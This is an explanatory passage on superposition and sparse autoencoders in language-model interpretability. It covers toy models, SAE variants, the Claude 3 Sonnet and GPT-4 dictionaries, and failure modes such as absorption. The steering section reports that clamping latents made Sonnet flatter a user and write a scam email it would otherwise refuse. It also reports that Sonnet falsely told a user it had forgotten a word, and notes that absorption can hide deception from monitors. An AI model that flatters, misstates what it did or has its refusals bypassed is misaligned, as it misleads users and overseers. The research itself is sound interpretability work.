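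In 2021, Elhage and colleagues thought that the clearest way to understand MLP layers would be to find individually interpretable neurons, but they had found few. Circuit tracing later addressed this problem by building circuits from the latents of sparse networks.

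## Superposition, or more concepts than neurons

By 2022, researchers had found many neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network may represent more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks in which this happens. Their work helped shift the field from describing neurons to learning large "dictionaries" of directions in the network's activations.

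### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions can have only d directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but the number that can all be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d.

The overlap between two directions is the dot product of the unit vectors that point along them. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in d dimensions, the overlap typically has a size of about 1/√d. That is about 0.7 in two dimensions, but only 0.009 in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream, where two random directions are typically within about half a degree of perpendicular. A standard probability argument shows that this space has room for more than 10 trillion directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.1.

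The small overlaps still matter because they add up. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, and this also picks up a little of every other active feature. If k other features are active at strength 1 along random directions in d dimensions, the total interference is typically about √(k/d). In GPT-3's residual stream, 100 active features would cause an error of about 0.09, which is tolerable when the feature being read has a strength of 1. With 10,000, the error would be about 0.9.

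The extra directions are therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Many features of language seem to be sparse, since few sentences mention any given person or place. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training leads a network to use this extra room. Their toy model takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a vector h with only m dimensions, and tries to recover the original values:

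h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction along which the model represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions. The vector b then adds an adjustable offset to each result, and the ReLU turns negative values into zero.

The researchers varied the features' sparsity and importance. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When it isn't zero, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The importance Iᵢ determines how much errors on feature i count in training:

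loss = sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs and features

In one experiment, the model had two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When all the features were active on every input, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

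The model gains from representing an extra feature but loses from the interference this causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out a simple case in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number:

h = x₁ − x₂

ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active. Then h is 0, and both features are read as 0. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2p². Dropping one feature and always reading it as 0 gives an error of p. With p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 if the features share h and 0.1 if one is dropped. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The low error depends on the ReLU, because even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are.

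Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse both features were and how important the second was relative to the first. The models either represented only the more important feature or stored both in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind replicated the experiment and found that if both features are important and often active, the model may instead represent them along the same direction, without distinguishing between them.

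### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions at 120 degrees to each other show how the interference works. Take the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each pair of which has an overlap of −0.5, and set the offsets to zero:

| True feature values | Activation h | Dot products with the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
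| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the model recovers all three values exactly. With two equally strong features, the model outputs each at half its true value. If one is half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the output. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

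If three features are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, this happens on 50% of inputs.

### Geometric arrangements and the toy model's assumptions

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

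Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For the three directions above, this gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, as one would expect when three features share two dimensions. As the researchers varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions. Features formed tetrahedra (3/4), triangles (2/3), opposite pairs (1/2) and pentagons (2/5), with different groups at right angles to each other. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves. The researchers suspected that such neat geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

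The main experiments assume that features are sparse and independent, and the researchers know every feature in advance because they generate the data. With a real language model, nobody has a list of its features or knows how sparse or important each one is. Features of real text also tend to occur together. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that the model represented features that always occur together at right angles where it could, and represented features that never occur together in opposite directions.

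Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small models to compress lists of which words appear in passages of internet text. When words often occurred together, their directions could overlap positively, so that the interference made each word easier to read instead of adding noise to remove. The models also arranged features in circles and in clusters of related meaning. Real language models do this too, and the standard account of superposition had not explained it.

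### Storage in the residual stream, computation in neurons

The vector h in the toy model resembles a transformer's residual stream because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates and it only stores features for a later step to read. The argument for superposition in the residual stream relies largely on comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but only 12,288 dimensions in its stream, so even the vectors for single tokens cannot all be perpendicular. Coordinates that respond to unrelated things are weak evidence of superposition here, because the stream has no privileged basis and its coordinates would probably look mixed anyway.

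In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied four families of open language models and found strong superposition, where the models represent all the features but with overlaps. The squared overlaps shrank in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as their version of the toy model predicts. However, they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix that produces the token scores. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves the intermediate layers unmeasured.

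Superposition among MLP neurons is a different claim. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so features that share a neuron can disrupt each other, and one would expect training to separate them if there were enough neurons. The layer also has to compute new features, not just store existing ones. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that computes absolute values. An exact computation takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were often active, each neuron responded to a single feature, but when they were very sparse, every neuron responded to many. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others, a pattern that researchers had also seen in language models.

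Computing with shared neurons is harder than storing features in them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that the number of features a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth that must be able to perform any task in certain families of logical tasks. The number of features such a network can store grows exponentially with its width.

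Training may also fail to find a solution in which features share neurons. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the low error suggested that the network computed more functions than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, later experiments traced the low error to an unintended mixing of the features in the target outputs. Without the mixing, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest. It shared neurons among all 100 only when the training loss penalised large errors more heavily.

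### Compound words in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in the MLP neurons of real language models. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a feature using at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, the feature may have a dedicated neuron, but if it needs several neurons, the feature may be spread across them. The team tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, varying k from 256 down to 1.

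Their clearest evidence for superposition came from 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The probes had to distinguish "social security" from other phrases that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The team then added the activations of three such neurons from one layer. The unrelated phrases that activated one neuron mostly did not activate the others, so the total was higher for "social security" than for almost every other combination of tokens they observed.

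Compound words suit superposition well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given position, so two of these features are never active together. In the three-direction example, errors arose when two features were active together. The early layers also tended to have neurons with large input weights and large negative offsets, as the researchers expected of neurons that detect phrases in superposition.

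Other features seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in code in the Go programming language. In the smallest model, setting a neuron for French text to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% and had little effect on other text. The researchers could not rule out that such neurons also respond to something very rare.

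A feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, none of which is polysemantic. A model could also have enough dimensions for all its features but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. To test this, the team compared single neurons with random directions as predictors on the compound words. The neurons did better, so their axes seem to matter.

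The team did not identify more features than neurons, which would be needed to demonstrate superposition conclusively. They argued that there must be more features because GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. Polysemantic neurons can also form in a network with enough neurons for every feature, if the random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron and training leaves them there. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in trained models. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and in 2026 some researchers argued that it does not explain these models' neurons.

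### Recovering more directions than dimensions

If the superposition hypothesis is right, reading neurons one by one would miss most of a model's features, however well each neuron is described. Researchers would instead need an overcomplete set of directions, one with more directions than the space has dimensions.

Such a set allows many descriptions of the same activation. In the three-direction example, the activation (1, 0) could mean that only the first feature is active, at strength 1, or that the three features have strengths 2, 1 and 1, because their contributions add up to the same vector. If features are sparse, the first description is far more likely. In compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, the same assumption often makes it possible to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. The directions are usually known in compressed sensing, but interpretability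 researchers have to find them too.

Elhage and colleagues considered avoiding the problem by training models without superposition. In the toy model, a penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but increased the error. They expected a large drop in performance for a language model, which may benefit greatly from the extra features.

The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and search its activations for feature directions after training. This doesn't affect performance, but researchers would not know how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues imagined that the search might involve processing the activations of millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and perhaps finding a thousand times as many directions as neurons. Even a complete list of features might not make the model's circuits easy to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe in *A Toy Model of Interference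 Weights* (2025) how superposition also affects the weights between features, leaving connections that are side effects of the overlap.

Researchers nevertheless pursued this approach. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, the toy models prompted efforts to find the directions through dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

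## Sparse autoencoders and how they were scaled up

Dictionary learning is a method for finding a set of directions, called a dictionary, so that each vector in a large collection is approximately a sum of a few of them. The method comes from signal processing and neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data, and used the result to model how neurons in the brain might encode natural images. In their model, the dictionary entries stood for neurons. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activations of artificial neurons as the data and the dictionary entries as candidate features.

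Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) published an early application of dictionary learning to transformers, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They suggested that a transformer's vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of elementary parts, which they called transformer factors. They learned one dictionary for vectors from several layers and interpreted each factor by the texts that activated it most. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, this dictionary was not overcomplete, so it could not have separated more features than the vectors had dimensions.

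Classic dictionary learning searches for the best combination of directions separately for each vector, which is slow for billions of vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also worried that such a search might be powerful enough to find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. They instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which replaces the search with one layer of weighted sums and a ReLU, a computation about as powerful as an MLP layer's.

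### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. In an SAE, the input has to pass through a wide layer in which only a few units, the latents, are active at a time. Training one takes five steps:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector x at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer.
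2. For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of x and adds an offset.
3. A ReLU turns these sums into the latents' activations, f.
4. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results, which gives the rebuilt vector x̂.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make x̂ close to x while keeping f sparse.

In symbols:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

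x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct every vector perfectly using meaningless directions.

Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that count unchanged, so the count provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty changes gradually, but training could lower it without changing the SAE's output by halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

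The three directions at 120 degrees from the toy model of superposition show what an SAE can recover. Suppose an SAE has three latents, and both its encoder weights and its decoder directions match the true ones. Without a penalty, its offsets can stay at zero. With λ = 0.2, the best offset for inputs with a single feature is −0.1:

| True feature values | Activation x | Latents, no penalty | Rebuilt | Latents, λ = 0.2 | Rebuilt |
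|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, 0 | (0.75, 0) | 0.65, 0, 0 | (0.65, 0) |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | (0.2, 0.35) |

In the first row, the SAE finds the right feature, but the penalty makes it underestimate the feature's strength, an effect called shrinkage. A latent activation of f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + 0.2f. The loss is 0.2 at f = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 at f = 0.9. With λ = 1, the SAE would reconstruct only half of the activation. Shrinkage doesn't make the description any sparser, since one latent is active either way.

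The other two rows contain errors even without a penalty, because of the same interference as in the toy model. The latent values 1, 1, 0 would rebuild the third activation exactly, and a slower search could find them, but an encoder that computes one weighted sum per latent can't.

### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, sometimes by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they described a model with a single neuron and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about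 0.82. If the neuron is active for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language model training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

The team then decomposed the activations of a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, without changing the model. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents most closely.

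One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron was equivalent to this latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Another SAE, trained on a second model that had started from different random weights, had a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

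The researchers had chosen this example because it was easy to check. For a broader comparison, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using texts from the whole range of each unit's activations, not just the top examples. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small and the rater belonged to the team, but latents also did better in automated tests. When Anthropic's Claude used a description of a unit to judge which next tokens the unit would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

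An SAE might find readable latents only because text has patterns. As a control, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer latents therefore depend on what the model has learned.

To measure how much of the layer the latents captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

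Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had published similar findings shortly before in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Their SAEs' latents scored higher on automated interpretability tests than directions found by comparable methods. Training the SAEs required only unlabelled activations, and it took orders of magnitude less computation than training the language models.

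### Dead latents, shrinkage and the choice of sparsity

Larger dictionaries have more dead latents, which output zero on every input. A latent dies when its weighted sum is negative on every input, because the ReLU then always outputs zero and the latent receives no gradient that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding poorly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

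Shrinkage comes from using one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to express how strongly. Suppose four latents have weighted sums of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 on one input, and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.6 on another, and that only values above 0.5 reflect a feature that is really present. The main designs then treat them as follows:

| Design | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
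| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU with offsets lowered by 0.3 | 1.7, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |

A plain ReLU lets through false positives. Lowering the offsets removes them but also shrinks the correct values.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split the encoder into two parts. One part, the gate, determines which latents are active, and the other estimates their strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the estimated strengths. In typical settings, gated SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the original design with half as many active latents, and human raters found latents from the two designs similarly interpretable.

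Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. It also lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they must train an SAE to see how many a given λ produces. The drawback is that TopK keeps k latents on every token, even when fewer or more would represent the token better.

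JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, with a separate threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combined it with a penalty on the number of active latents. For any single input, a tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient. But the loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly, because a few values lie close to the threshold, and the team used those values to estimate the gradient. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU rebuilt activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK. Randomly chosen latents from the three designs were about equally interpretable.

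Even with these improvements, researchers have no agreed way to decide how sparse an SAE should be, or how much reconstruction error to accept in return. Sparsity and reconstruction error are only stand-ins for interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

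### Thirty-four million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAEs used the original ReLU design, except that the penalty multiplied each latent's activation by the length of its direction, which was another way to close the loophole.

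| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Latents left (approx.) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The training loss fell roughly as a power law as the researchers used more computation, so they could use smaller runs to plan the largest one. The last column shows what the team calls feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary.

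Many latents responded to a subject rather than to particular words. One activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. It activated more weakly on related things, such as other bridges and tourist attractions.

Another latent responded to errors in code. It activated on the misspelling of the variable "right" as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they lowered it far below zero on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

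The team also looked for latents related to safety, and found some for security vulnerabilities, backdoors, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, since any model trained on a wide range of text will have learned about lying and flattery. Knowing when the latents are active would matter more. In one test, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and Sonnet answered that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised it to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet's answer included the word and an explanation that it could not forget.

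The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a subject had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would require much more computation than training Sonnet had.

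### Steering with the Golden Gate Bridge

The researchers changed the model's behaviour by clamping a latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so passing the rebuilt vector on to the next layer would also introduce errors. They therefore kept the part of the activation that the SAE had missed and changed only the chosen latent's contribution:

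new activation = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ is the latent's current activation, c is the chosen value and dᵢ is the latent's direction. If the latent is at 0 and its highest value on ordinary text is 5, clamping it at ten times that maximum adds 50 times its direction. The researchers did this at every token position and let the rest of the model run as usual.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet begin to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for flattery made it lavish praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", and clamping one for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it would otherwise have refused to do.

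The researchers had chosen the labels by looking only at the texts that activate each latent, so these experiments are evidence that a label also describes the latent's effect. But interesting results usually required setting a latent to values that never occur on ordinary text, perhaps because related latents normally act together and the researchers changed only one. Steering is therefore much better evidence of what a latent can do than of what it does at its usual strength. Even more extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically made the output nonsense.

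### Sixteen million latents in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. They also trained many smaller ones to find out how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents n and the number active at once, k. For k = 32, the formula they fitted to SAEs trained until they stopped improving works out as

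error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation. Increasing the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million lowers the error from about 0.42 to 0.30. However many latents one adds, the error stays above 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum can't capture. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

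Substituting the rebuilt activations into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the type of measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The measure is more informative for a single MLP layer, because the rest of the model still works when that layer's activations are zeroed.

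Many latents were also less clear than their best examples suggested. In a large fraction of the randomly chosen texts that activated them, the latents did not yet respond to one recognisable thing, especially in GPT-4. Gao and colleagues hoped that larger SAEs and better training would help.

### Labels and open dictionaries

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so language models write the labels, usually with the procedure that Bills and colleagues had applied to neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the texts that activated a latent matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For four latents with simple meanings, nearly all the texts with strong activations matched the description, and those with weak activations matched less well.

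This rating checks whether the subject is present when the latent is active. Checking whether the latent is active whenever the subject is present is harder, because that requires a representative set of texts on the subject. A description can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly on the method of Bills and colleagues. This problem is worse in larger dictionaries because they contain more specialised latents.

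Outside researchers could not run experiments on Claude or GPT-4, whose weights are private. Gao and colleagues released SAEs for GPT-2 small, and in 2024 Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* described it as a kind of microscope for examining how the models reach their decisions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, a related kind of sparse network that stands in for an MLP layer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that there are SAEs for both the base and chat versions of the models. By then, however, the Google DeepMind team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

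The public website Neuronpedia lets people explore these latents without writing code. On its *Gemma-3-27B* page, visitors can search the written descriptions, browse latents by layer, open one by number or pick one at random. The site also has a steering tool. A separate demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers safety-related latents in the largest chat model.

### Discovery without labels, and the missing connections

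Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples of a property chosen in advance, so it can find properties nobody was looking for. For instance, the researchers who asked Sonnet to forget a word had not planned to test for internal conflict. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to this kind of discovery.

Researchers can also reuse an SAE many times after training it once, finding a relevant latent with one or two prompts. The Sonnet team compared this with building a steering direction from the same few prompts, by subtracting the average activation on unrelated text from the average on text about the subject. In seven cases chosen because steering with a latent worked, the simpler method worked in two. This selection favored latents, and the team expected that the simpler method might do as well or better if given more examples.

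An SAE shows what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how the model computed it. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed each active latent in turn to measure the effect on the score for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These look like steps in a chain of reasoning, and most would have been hard to find from activation alone, since the Lakers latent, for example, ranked only 70th by that measure.

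The team described this example as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the same method found no interesting intermediate steps. Even in this example, the experiment measured only how each latent affected the answer. It did not show whether the Lakers latent led to the California latent, or which attention heads and MLP neurons carried out that step.

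## Tests of sparse autoencoders and the dispute over their value

Early results raised the hope that a large enough SAE would list the features a language model actually uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explained that such a list would have to be complete, have no equally good alternative, and contain only features that don't break down into simpler ones. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested whether SAEs meet these conditions and how they compare with simpler tools on practical tasks.

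### Structure in the reconstruction error

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 implied that some reconstruction error would remain however large the dictionary was. That would matter little if the error were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it was in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by trying to predict the error. They ran about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models through published SAEs and recorded each error vector, x − x̂. They fitted linear regressions from x to the error on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

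The regressions typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. The SAEs were therefore repeatedly missing the same directions. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

A bigger dictionary may capture some of what an SAE misses, but probably not all. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error that the regressions could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents was fixed. New SAEs trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were harder to interpret. This part of the error still harmed next-token predictions in proportion to its size.

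### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, as with the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, need not mislead researchers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and use them together.

They also found a problem that is harder to notice, which they call absorption. Another SAE had a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A separate latent responded to "short" and its variants. When the team asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing this second latent did far more damage than removing any other. They then repeated the test after taking out the part of the latent's direction that a probe uses to detect an initial S, and the effect disappeared.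 The latent for "short" had carried the first-letter information in place of the general S latent.

The cause is the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). An SAE with two latents can rebuild both of these tokens exactly in two ways:

| Token | Activation | Separate latents for the letter and the word | Latents with absorption |
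|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

With absorption, the second latent's direction is (0.71, 0.71), which already includes the letter. The L1 penalty for "short" falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, and only one latent is active instead of two. Training therefore favours the version that is harder to interpret. The same can happen whenever one feature occurs only with a more general one, as "short" does with "starts with S".

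Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a serious problem for safety monitoring, because a latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the texts that activate it most.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

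Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

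Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents are often combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. This representation is sparser but contains no new information.

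The team looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second SAE represented each latent as a sum of about four simpler parts on average. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

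The researchers concluded that no single dictionary size is right for every task and that users should try several for each. They did not test SAEs as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

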